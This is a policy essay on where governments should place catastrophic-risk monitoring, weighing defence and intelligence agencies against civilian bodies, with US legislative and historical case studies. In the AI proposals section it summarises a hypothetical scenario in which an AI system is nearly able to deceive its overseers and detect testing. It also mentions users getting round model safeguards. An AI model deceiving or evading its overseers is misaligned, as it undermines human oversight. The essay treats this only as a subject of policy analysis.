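# Should defence and cybersecurity agencies monitor catastrophic risks?

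## What catastrophic-risk monitoring is and where governments place it

Catastrophic-risk monitoring is continuous work to detect, assess and report signs of events that could kill or disable very large numbers of people. Such events include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes, supervolcanic eruptions and failures or misuse of very capable AI systems. Governments already do some of this work, but they spread it across many offices. In the United States, NASA looks for asteroids, the Geological Survey watches volcanoes and the health department tracks outbreaks. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, finds that international governance also deals with hazards one by one. Sundaram and Mani doubt that even the governance of nuclear and biological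 weapons, which is the most advanced, covers the most extreme scenarios.

There is no agreed threshold for how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. U.S. federal law defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Neither definition includes a number. The scholarly thresholds that Sundaram and Mani collect range from 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses to the deaths of a tenth or a quarter of the world's population. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on upper estimates, so by deaths alone it passes the 10 million threshold only on the higher estimates. The 1918 influenza killed about 5.4% of the people then alive, based on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths. If the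 threshold is 10% or more, monitors have almost no past cases from which to learn the warning signs.

Lists of hazards also vary. The statute names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani could not determine how Congress chose them. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has chapters on ecological collapse and on AI in military decision-making, but none on pandemics or volcanoes.

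### The four steps of monitoring

Monitoring has four steps: collecting signals, assessing what they mean, warning the people who can act, and deciding what to publish or withhold.

Astronomers find asteroids through telescope surveys, then compute each one's orbit and probability of impact, refining both as new observations come in. They also have good background rates for impacts. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, estimates that an object about 30 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, hits Earth about once every 100 years, and one of about 3,000 metres, which would devastate the whole planet, roughly once every 10 million years. Warnings go to the agencies that might try to deflect the object or evacuate the area below it. Publishing an asteroid's orbit carries little security risk, because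 it does not affect the asteroid's course, and it lets other observatories check the calculation.

An AI model is a harder case from the second step on. Suppose a government testing team gives a new model a set of tasks, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and records how many it completes. The score measures what the model can do under test, but not whether anyone will use it that way, whether defenders would stop them or how far the damage would spread. Willis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe was deeply uncertain, with little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling behind any estimate. They listed ways to lower the risk, including monitoring after release and keeping the ability to roll a system back, but marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways were too unclear to plan for. Warnings would go first to the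 developer and to the people who defend networks. Deciding what to publish after that is difficult, because the details that let outside researchers check the finding may also help an attacker repeat it.

### Hostile threats, accidents and natural hazards

A hostile threat comes from someone who intends harm. In an accident, human activity causes harm that nobody intended, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. A natural hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, can occur without a human cause.

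The difference affects which agency is suitable because it determines where the evidence is and who will react to the monitor's findings. Hostile actors hide their preparations and adapt to what they learn about the monitor, which favours intelligence methods and some secrecy. Evidence of an accident is usually held by a laboratory or company that may fear blame, so the monitor needs either inspection powers or a reputation that makes people willing to report. Natural hazards can be monitored mostly with sensors and open data.

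The cause of an outbreak is often unknown when monitoring is most useful. A widely accepted definition of global catastrophic biological risk, which Sundaram and Mani quote, covers natural outbreaks, deliberate releases and laboratory escapes, and all three can look the same in the first hospital reports. International law still treats them separately, and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the main forum only for deliberate use. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for assessing the risk from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen. A government that assigns pandemics to a security agency because some could be attacks is making that choice before it knows which kind it will face.

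The cause of a disaster can also determine which law funds the response. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) describes two early disputes, over President Carter's federal emergency declarations for the chemical contamination at Love Canal, New York, in 1978 and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in the Mariel boatlift in 1980. A federal auditor later told the Senate that such uses of disaster law had caused considerable controversy over whether the law covered non-natural catastrophes.

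AI risks can be hostile or accidental, and one model may present both. The American statute refers to "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", and it also calls asteroids and supervolcanoes "threats". Securitisation is the process by which an audience accepts that a problem is a matter of survival and lets ordinary rules lapse. Scholars who study it would say that calling all these risks "threats" could do harm.

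### Five meanings of "embedding"

Embedding means placing monitoring inside an existing defence, intelligence or cybersecurity agency, or paying for it from such an agency's budget. In practice people use the word for at least five arrangements:

- **Funding:** whose budget pays for the staff, sensors and studies.
- **Host:** which agency employs the monitors and runs their systems.
- **Legal mandate:** what the law obliges or permits the monitor to do.
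- **Publication:** who can release a finding, delay it or classify it.
- **Reporting line:** which officials and legislative committees receive the results.

A domestic-security department can commission a risk assessment from a defence research institute, and the results can still be public. In 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute to compare natural and man-made dangers to the country, and RAND (2018) published the method and results. A single agency may also publish some documents and withhold others. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates the national response to disasters, publishes most of its federal operational plans but keeps its prevention plan and an annex on protecting key leaders off public systems.

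### One law through all five

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 became law as part of that year's defence authorisation act, but Congress gave the work to Homeland Security and FEMA. The original bill would have placed it higher in government, according to the report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The President would have had 90 days to set up an interagency committee that included the Director of National Intelligence and had a senior FEMA official as co-chair. The bill required the interagency committee to produce an unclassified risk report, with an optional classified version, and a public response strategy.

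The interagency committee had been dropped by 11 October, when the Congressional Record (2022) printed the measure as a proposed amendment to the defence bill. The amendment's table of contents had a section on "assessment" where the original had one on the committee. The version that became law on 23 December also lacked the intelligence director and both publication requirements. The defence bill was mainly a means of passing the measure, since the amendment's sponsors had filed it under homeland security and governmental affairs. Finding out how far the work is embedded in defence requires looking at the five arrangements separately.

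The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator jointly coordinate the assessment. FEMA is a civilian agency, though it has a history in security. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1979 executive order made it responsible for both emergency management and civil defence, and it was independent until the Department of Homeland Security absorbed it in 2003. The analysts worked at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre that RAND runs for the department.

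The Act has no funding clause. The Congressional Budget Office expected no direct spending from the earlier bill and did not estimate its discretionary costs. Willis and colleagues name Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate as the sponsor of their study, so the money came from a domestic-security department, not the Pentagon.

In a defence act, Congress required a report on catastrophic risk within one year and another every ten years. Each must include expert estimates of cumulative risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade. The U.S. Code also requires a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that the armed forces are occupied by a conflict or otherwise unable to help much. The Secretary gains no new authority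 except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The assessments are periodic, and the continuous collection of signals stays with whichever agencies already do it.

The Act no longer requires an unclassified report, so officials can decide whether to publish one. RAND's study did appear, marked as approved for public release and with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect official Homeland Security opinion. That notice is easy to miss, and Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, credited the department with publishing the assessment. Willis and colleagues describe their study as informing FEMA's response to the Act, which leaves it unclear whether the study is the report that Congress ordered or material for it.

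Defence has its strongest role in the reporting line. The report goes to four congressional committees, including the House and Senate Armed Services committees. The officials whom Homeland Security must consult include the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Environmental Protection Agency.

The Act is therefore a poor precedent for having defence agencies run catastrophic-risk monitoring. It shows that a legislature can legislate on the subject through a defence bill, and keep the defence committees informed, while leaving the work to civilian agencies.

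RAND's findings also bear on the choice of agency, because the dangers that look most like a job for security agencies are largely the ones with the least evidence to assess. Willis and colleagues judged that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase, except for the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes. They put the interval between supereruptions at about 15,000 years, but the published estimates they reported for the probability of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to above 80%. In their comparison of the evidence, intentional pandemics and unaligned artificial general intelligence (a broadly capable system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) ranked near the bottom. They advised governments to make plans where adequate evidence supports the assessment, and to fund research where it does not.

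### What has happened under the Act since

The first report was due by 23 December 2023. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the study on 31 October 2024, about ten months later.

The later steps are harder to trace. Congress told Homeland Security to add the catastrophe strategy to each federal operational plan as an annex, but set no date for it. FEMA must hold an exercise within a year of the annex's addition, and a follow-up report to Congress is due a year after the exercise, so neither deadline starts to run until the annex is added. FEMA's planning page lists annexes for food and agriculture, power outages, chemical spills, nuclear incidents and biological incidents, but none for global catastrophe. The agency withholds some plans, so such an annex may still exist. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, a National Level Exercise began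 in April 2026 to test coordination between federal, state and private bodies, but it is unclear whether the exercise is connected with the Act.

FEMA, the host agency, has meanwhile become unstable. By February 2026 it had lost about 2,000 employees, and a presidential review council had drafted a plan to halve its workforce, NPR's *3 big changes are proposed for FEMA* (2026) reported. The council's final recommendations in May would raise the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50% and give the states more responsibility, according to WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). Bills in Congress range from making FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it. In late September its administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum that essentially redefines emergency management, according to *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management"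 Could Upend FEMA's Mission* (Gardner, 2026). FEMA is due to help write the next report under the Act by December 2033, but it is unclear what form the agency will have by then.

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 officials and others with policy roles in AI or biotechnology and found that many doubted existing governance was adequate. Several thought better systems would come only after a disaster. The researchers recruited this small sample through personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common these views are.

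### The four positions

Proposals for where to put monitoring fall into four groups:

- **Embed it:** defence and cybersecurity agencies should do the work, because they already have secret intelligence, large budgets and the attention of heads of government.
- **Keep it separate:** a civilian body should do it, because a monitor has to be free to publish and should not also use or promote the thing it warns about.
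- **Divide it:** civilian scientists should assess and publish, while security agencies handle hostile actors and the information that would help them.
- **Refuse the security label:** governments should not treat unproven risks as security threats at all, whichever agency studies them.

Supporters of all four can agree that somebody should look for asteroids. They disagree about who may suppress or delay a finding, and about whether money from a defence budget lasts longer than money from a science budget or merely comes with more conditions. They also disagree about how far security rules would close off research that outsiders need to see, and what surveillance powers a monitor would gain over citizens. Finally, they disagree about the errors each kind of agency might make. A security agency may exaggerate a danger on thin evidence, while a civilian agency may lack the access or standing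 to have its warnings taken seriously. Some of these arguments are beginning to be tested in the United States, where AI testing moved towards the National Security Agency in 2026.

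## The case for housing monitoring in defence and cybersecurity agencies

Supporters of housing monitoring in defence, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies argue that these agencies already have capabilities that might each take a new civilian body years to acquire. They collect secret intelligence on people who might cause a catastrophe on purpose, employ technical staff with security clearances, and run computers fit to hold classified data. Their watch centres work through the night and can reach people able to act on a warning. The agencies also have legal powers and access to ministers. The supporters' case depends on it being easier to bring scientists into a security agency than to build the same access around a group of scientists. It does not require intelligence officers to understand viruses or AI models better than scientists do.

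### Secret intelligence on hostile actors

Hostile actors hide their preparations, so a plan to release a pathogen or steal an AI model would not show up in hospital reports or published test scores until late. An informant or an intercepted message might reveal it while there is still time to stop it. Congress already relies on this kind of knowledge for AI. According to Lawfare, it used the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets American defence policy, to direct the National Security Agency's (NSA) AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Anyone writing that guidance should know how foreign intelligence services break into companies, and the NSA is well placed to find out because it combines signals intelligence with cybersecurity.

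This argument covers only hostile threats. Intelligence on foreign governments does not help astronomers find an asteroid, and when an AI model behaves in ways its makers did not intend, their own engineers will usually see it first. Supporters can answer that the cause of an outbreak is often unclear at first, so a health agency investigating an odd cluster of pneumonia cases would want to know at once whether a hostile state had been working on a similar pathogen.

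A more serious objection is that a civilian body can get access to secret intelligence without being part of an intelligence agency. It can hire some people with clearances and post them to a secure building, where they can read whatever is relevant to their work. If that is enough, the need for secret intelligence justifies an agreement between the two agencies rather than placing one inside the other. Supporters of housing monitoring in defence and cybersecurity agencies reply that the intelligence agency would still decide what to share and for how long. Visiting analysts can ask for reports on a subject, but they may not know that a particular report exists. They also cannot publish what they read, so the civilian body cannot freely use what it learns.

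### Meteor explosions recorded by military satellites

Asteroid science provides an example of lending. American defence satellites watch for missile launches and nuclear explosions, and their sensors also record the flash when a large meteoroid explodes in the atmosphere. Most of these explosions happen over oceans or empty land, where few civilian cameras point at the sky, so for decades the armed forces held the only near-global record. They began to share parts of it with scientists in the 1990s. In a 2002 paper in *Nature*, Peter Brown and colleagues used about 300 of the flashes, recorded over eight and a half years, to estimate how often objects of different sizes strike the Earth.

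In 2009 the US military classified its fireball data and stopped releasing them. Scientists who depended on the data could do little except ask the military to release them again. NASA and Air Force Space Command signed an agreement to resume sharing in January 2013. A month later an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the shock wave injured more than a thousand people. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then began to list the time, place and energy of fireballs on a public website. A map that NASA published in 2014 showed 556 events between 1994 and 2013, so the interruption had only delayed the data. In 2022 the Space Force also released records of how the brightness of individual fireballs changed as they burned.

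Supporters of embedding can fairly point out that civilian access lasted only as long as the military allowed it. But moving the astronomers into the Air Force would only have let them see every flash between 2009 and 2013, and they still could not have published the results. An agreement between the agencies restored publication without moving NASA's asteroid work. The military still does not publish the margin of error for each measurement, which makes the figures hard for outsiders to check.

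Fireball data are also unusually easy to share. The time and place of a flash reveal a little about the satellite that detected it, but nothing about a human source. A report on a foreign weapons laboratory could expose an informant, so an intelligence agency would share it with fewer people and might refuse to share it at all. The case for housing monitoring inside these agencies is therefore stronger for engineered pathogens and stolen AI models than the asteroid example suggests.

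### Cleared staff and secure computers

Some tests of dangerous capabilities require classified knowledge. To judge whether an AI model's answers would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know which answers are right. The model also needs protection from theft, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to give its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an office without secure computers. Security agencies have secure buildings and networks, and staff cleared to handle classified information.

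Having such staff somewhere in a department does not mean that they are available for monitoring. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This is a single office, and it oversees the military's own use of AI, but its vacancies suggest that a very large budget does not guarantee that a department will staff its oversight properly.

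Clearance rules also shrink the hiring pool. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, reports that more than half of the researchers at leading American AI companies are foreign nationals. The institute presents this as a security risk, but it is also a recruitment problem for a monitor inside a security agency, because an American security clearance normally requires citizenship. Much of the work involves no secrets, and a civilian body could hire some of these researchers to do it. Supporters may answer that a security agency could contract that work out, but that would mean accepting that much of the monitoring can be done elsewhere.

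### Warnings at any hour, and people who can act on them

Security agencies keep staff on watch at all times, which matters because a cyberattack on an electricity grid can unfold within hours, and a monitor staffed only during office hours may miss it. Civilian agencies also provide round-the-clock cover where governments are willing to fund it. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cites the 24-hour emergency phone lines of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board. Operators of nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on how serious it is. On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration, another civilian agency, closed American airspace within about an hour of the first plane striking the World Trade Center.

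Supporters' better argument is that an agency can respond faster when it has the power to act on its own warnings. The aviation agency could move fast because it controlled the airspace it needed to close. If a civilian AI monitor learned that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a powerful model, it would lose time handing the finding to an agency that could trace the thieves or disrupt their computers. In an outbreak, however, health officials trace contacts and distribute vaccines, so a defence agency that spotted the first cases would have to hand its finding to them.

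### Legal powers and standing with ministers

Intelligence chiefs routinely brief heads of government, so their warnings do not have to pass through a science ministry first. A minister who ignores such a warning takes a political risk. This is probably the hardest advantage for a new civilian body to copy.

Defence and cybersecurity agencies' access is a stronger argument for housing monitoring there than their legal powers. The American government's most forceful step against an AI model in June 2026 came from the Department of Commerce, which is civilian. As the America First Policy Institute recounts, Commerce used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign persons from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a demonstration that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic then cut off every user. By the end of the month, Commerce had lifted the controls on Fable, the less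 capable version that the public can use. The testing arrangement under Executive Order 14409, which involves the NSA, is voluntary.

An agency's standing with ministers helps only if the agency uses it to raise this particular danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which national security officials know that an AI system might escape human control and do not dismiss the idea, but rank it below China and AI-enabled weapons. The case is invented, so it is not evidence about real officials, but it illustrates an ordinary way for a warning to fail inside an agency with many other threats to watch.

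A monitor embedded in the Pentagon would have to bring bad news about AI to leaders who want to adopt it faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, read that line as a preview of how the department will balance speed against security. In September its chief AI official, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He added that up to two million people a week were using the department's own AI platform. Supporters can rightly reply that commanders have every reason to find out whether a system will fail in combat, but commanders have less reason to look for dangers that fall mainly on the public.

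### What proponents have proposed for AI

Proposals to treat AI as a national security problem often leave open which agency should handle it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They chose these cases because they considered them plausible, but did not estimate how likely each one was.

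In the loss-of-control case, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research. One generation of the system makes the work two to three times faster, and the next about ten times faster. Tests suggest the new system is nearly able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and can tell when they are testing it. The company uses it anyway because it fears a less careful rival will overtake it. Some employees are worried enough to warn the government, but they do not know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

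Several of the recommendations address that last problem. The government would regularly interview employees of AI companies, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place auditors inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, and officials would rehearse their response in drills. For the interviews, Wasil and colleagues suggested either the AI Safety Institute, a civilian testing centre, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Most of the plan would work in either kind of agency.

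Ortega, of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, proposed a legal duty to report incidents. Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security, with evidence for each specific claim. For example, a developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically able person with no cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws, and cite an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it.

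An incident is then any event that weakens one of the claims. Suppose the developer finds an attacker using the model for coaching on how to attack an electricity substation. The claim is now in doubt, and the developer has to notify the government within 24 hours of the discovery, even if no power was lost. The definition covers near misses, as incident rules in aviation and nuclear power do. It also means that engineers don't have to decide during an emergency whether an event "could plausibly" cause serious harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which Ortega set out to replace, uses that test.

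The agency that receives the report would coordinate any emergency response. Afterwards it could investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the model, including some of the model's inner workings. It could then order security changes at every relevant developer, not only the one where the failure happened.

Ortega acknowledges that the scheme gives developers an incentive to make fewer claims, because they would then have fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves for later work how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim and how the rules would apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

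When Ortega summarises the scheme, he gives these powers to "a government agency" without naming one. He models the scheme on civilian agencies, including the nuclear, aviation and transport safety agencies and the National Institutes of Health. A security agency could run it, but his evidence shows that civilian regulators already use very similar powers. That evidence supports compulsory reporting better than it supports embedding.

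The America First Policy Institute comes closer to an argument for embedding. It is concerned about models that only a company's own staff can use, which it estimates were about two months ahead of public models in early 2026. Ortega's scheme applies to public releases, and the institute says the government's voluntary testing covers only models planned for use outside the company. A developer could therefore build a system with new hacking abilities before any official knew it existed. A foreign state that stole the system would have better tools than the people defending American networks.

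The institute offers three remedies. Officials could interpret the existing voluntary scheme to include internal models. The President could require leading companies to submit each internal model as soon as it matches or exceeds the company's best existing model. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their internal models can do, how much computing power they devote to them and what weaknesses they have found. A classified set of tests would determine which models are covered.

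Those classified tests provide one of the better arguments for embedding, since a recipient without clearances could not fully interpret the results. But the institute does not propose to give the NSA sole charge. It lists the Treasury among the agencies that should have access to the models, and the civilian testing centre in the Department of Commerce among those that should receive the regular reports. It does not weigh the risk that wider access makes theft easier. If companies hand over copies of their best models, each agency that holds one becomes another place from which a foreign state might steal it.

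### Whether an existing department is quicker

The last argument is that existing agencies can start sooner. A new body needs a law, premises, managers and staff, and clearances for those who handle secrets, whereas Congress can give an existing department a job in a single clause. It did so for advanced AI in December 2025, when it told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported the plan as House and Senate negotiators published their compromise on the fiscal 2026 defence bill. The clause is among the Act's cyberspace provisions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises.

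The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee very senior members. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the chief financial officer and the chief AI officer. Every official named in the law works in the Department of Defense. The Secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers" and other parts of the department, which could include the NSA, but the law reserves no seat for a civilian science or health agency.

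Monitoring is only part of the committee's work. It must forecast the development of AI models and related technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, and assess what America's adversaries are doing with AI and how to defend against it. Its other duties concern the department's own use of advanced AI, including safeguards against misuse and humans' ability to override a system. Congress did not ask it to look for dangerous behaviour in models that American companies are developing for use outside the department.

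The law requires more openness than the catastrophic-risk act of 2022, from which Congress dropped the requirement for an unclassified report. The Deputy Secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, and must make the unclassified part public. Legislators can evidently place work inside a defence department and still require the department to publish the findings.

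Secretary Hegseth had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. Senator Jim Banks wrote to him in March to request a briefing on the department's plans. By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that Hegseth had established the committee or that it had met. They did not think this was necessarily a cause for concern, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step. But the law provides no dedicated staff or money, and it requires the committee to meet only once every three months. This means it may have met just three or four times before its report is due, and its busy members may be tempted to delegate the work to junior officials. The committee is due to close on 31 December 2027.

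A neighbouring provision is hardly faster, giving the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a common method for assessing the AI models it uses and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. The requirement might therefore not cover a powerful experimental model with a few dozen users.

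Supporters could say, with some justification, that a part-time committee is a poor test of embedding monitoring in an existing agency, because its failure would not show that a well-funded unit inside the NSA would fail too. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to spur action on software modernisation and autonomous systems, but they warn that such a committee can become a formality unless its members put time into it. However, an existing agency's supposed head start depends on someone assigning people and money to the new task, and a new body would need much the same.

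Congress has not clearly decided what should follow the steering committee. None of the AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues list from the earlier drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bills would extend it. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), and negotiators were still working on a joint text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

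A draft from the House Armed Services Committee contains the nearest thing to a monitoring provision, a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It resembles part of Ortega's scheme but covers the department, not AI developers in general. Two House members from North Carolina also offered amendments, both titled *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Foushee's proposed a review of catastrophic and other significant risks from the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI, and Harrigan's proposed changes to the law governing the chief AI officer's work. It is unclear whether the House adopted either one. The Pentagon has since renamed the chief AI officer's organisation the "Super Intelligence Office" and said that its mission remains the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

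## The case for a separate civilian monitor

Supporters of a separate civilian monitor can accept that defence and intelligence agencies know things that a civilian body does not. They worry about what such an agency does with a finding once it has one. Their argument has four premises:

- An agency that uses a technology has reason to understate its dangers.
- Outsiders can check only what a monitor publishes.
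- Foreign governments and scientists are slower to trust a foreign intelligence service than a scientific office.
- People trained to look for enemies may miss accidents and slow harms.

### When the monitor's employer uses the technology

An agency has a mission conflict when it must warn of a danger that it also uses, promotes or exploits. This conflict can do damage even if nobody lies. Suppose an analyst in a defence department finds that a model gives confident wrong answers when fed false sensor data. Her report goes to officials who have already promised the model to commanders. They may ask for more tests, or accept that the problem is real but judge it tolerable. Either decision would be defensible, but the public would not learn of the problem.

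Commanders may want to hear about failures in combat, but they don't have the same interest in hearing about flaws that their own side can exploit. An agency that breaks into foreign computers loses a means of access whenever it helps fix the software it exploits. Critics of the NSA often cite its record on encryption standards as an example of this conflict of interest.

But the premise also applies to civilian agencies. A commerce ministry that wants to export AI, or a science ministry trying to attract AI companies, has something to lose from an alarming report. The premise therefore supports keeping the monitor separate from anyone who uses or promotes the technology, military or civilian.

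### What outsiders can check

When a monitor publishes its data and methods, anyone can check them for mistakes. If the report is secret, only people with clearances can check it. Supporters of embedding answer that legislators and inspectors with clearances can review secret work, and that Congress can order publication, as it did for the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. Both points are fair, but such reviewers are few and cannot freely consult outside specialists, and the department still decides what goes into the classified annex when it is ordered to publish.

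Enforcing openness rules may also require a lawsuit. In November 2026 a federal judge described the activities of Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel on emerging technology, as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Three watchdog groups had sued under the law that requires many federal advisory committees to open their meetings and records. The case is only an illustration, because the panel does not monitor catastrophic risks and the court has not yet decided whether it broke the law.

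### Trust abroad

In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination drive in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban then used the story against polio vaccinators, and in 2014 the White House said the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes for its operations. A disease monitor depends on foreign hospitals to send samples and admit to outbreaks early, and they have less reason to do so if they suspect the recipient is a spy.

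Governments can evidently work with a foreign intelligence service when it offers advice that they can check for themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, yet agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines for secure AI development that it published with its American counterpart in November 2023. China and Russia were not among the 18, however, and a pandemic monitor would need data from both. The case for a separate civilian monitor is strongest where the monitor has to ask other countries for information.

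### Accidents and slow harms

American intelligence analysts recognised a Soviet anthrax accident before independent scientists did. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The analysts suspected the laboratory early on, while the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among the scientists who thought the meat explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

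In 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins on villages in Laos and Cambodia. Meselson and his colleagues examined samples of this "yellow rain" and concluded that it was honeybee droppings. Suspicion of an enemy appears to have led analysts to mistake a natural event for an attack.

Supporters usually state the premise too broadly. Intelligence services can be good at finding a rival's accidents, because they already watch its laboratories. They have less reason to look for a leak at home, or for a harm that builds up over decades and has no culprit.

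### The May–Johnson bill

The best-known American fight over civilian control concerned atomic energy. In the autumn of 1945 the Army still ran the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs, and Congress had to decide who would take over. The War Department drafted a bill, and on 3 October President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. It was called the May–Johnson bill after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson.

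*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) recounts that the bill would have put all forms of atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. The commissioners would have served part-time, while a full-time administrator ran the daily work. The administrator and his deputy could both have been serving officers. The Army would therefore not have owned atomic energy outright, but it could have kept much of the practical control over it.

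General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill along with the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They argued that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings.

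Many scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the bill. They had put up with military control during the war and saw no reason to continue it in peacetime. Those at Oak Ridge wanted to exchange scientific information freely again, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex. The Chicago group sought help from Edward Levi, a law professor, who objected that the bill "would constitute a judgement as to how research can be best carried out", according to the Nuclear Museum. His objection would also have applied to a civilian commission with the same powers.

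The scientists wrote to Congress in such numbers that the House Military Affairs Committee began to rework the bill. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some of them talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Backing for the bill weakened late in the year, and Truman withdrew his support.

### The McMahon Act

Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. On 20 December 1945, after weeks of hearings, he introduced a substitute bill that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners. Groves opposed the bill. According to Atomic Archive, he thought its security provisions were weak and its military presence too small, and he expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people than full-time ones.

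Truman now backed civilian control, partly for diplomatic reasons. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon* he wrote that the commission, which would run the American programme, should also be able to carry out immediately any international agreement on inspection or the production of fissionable material.

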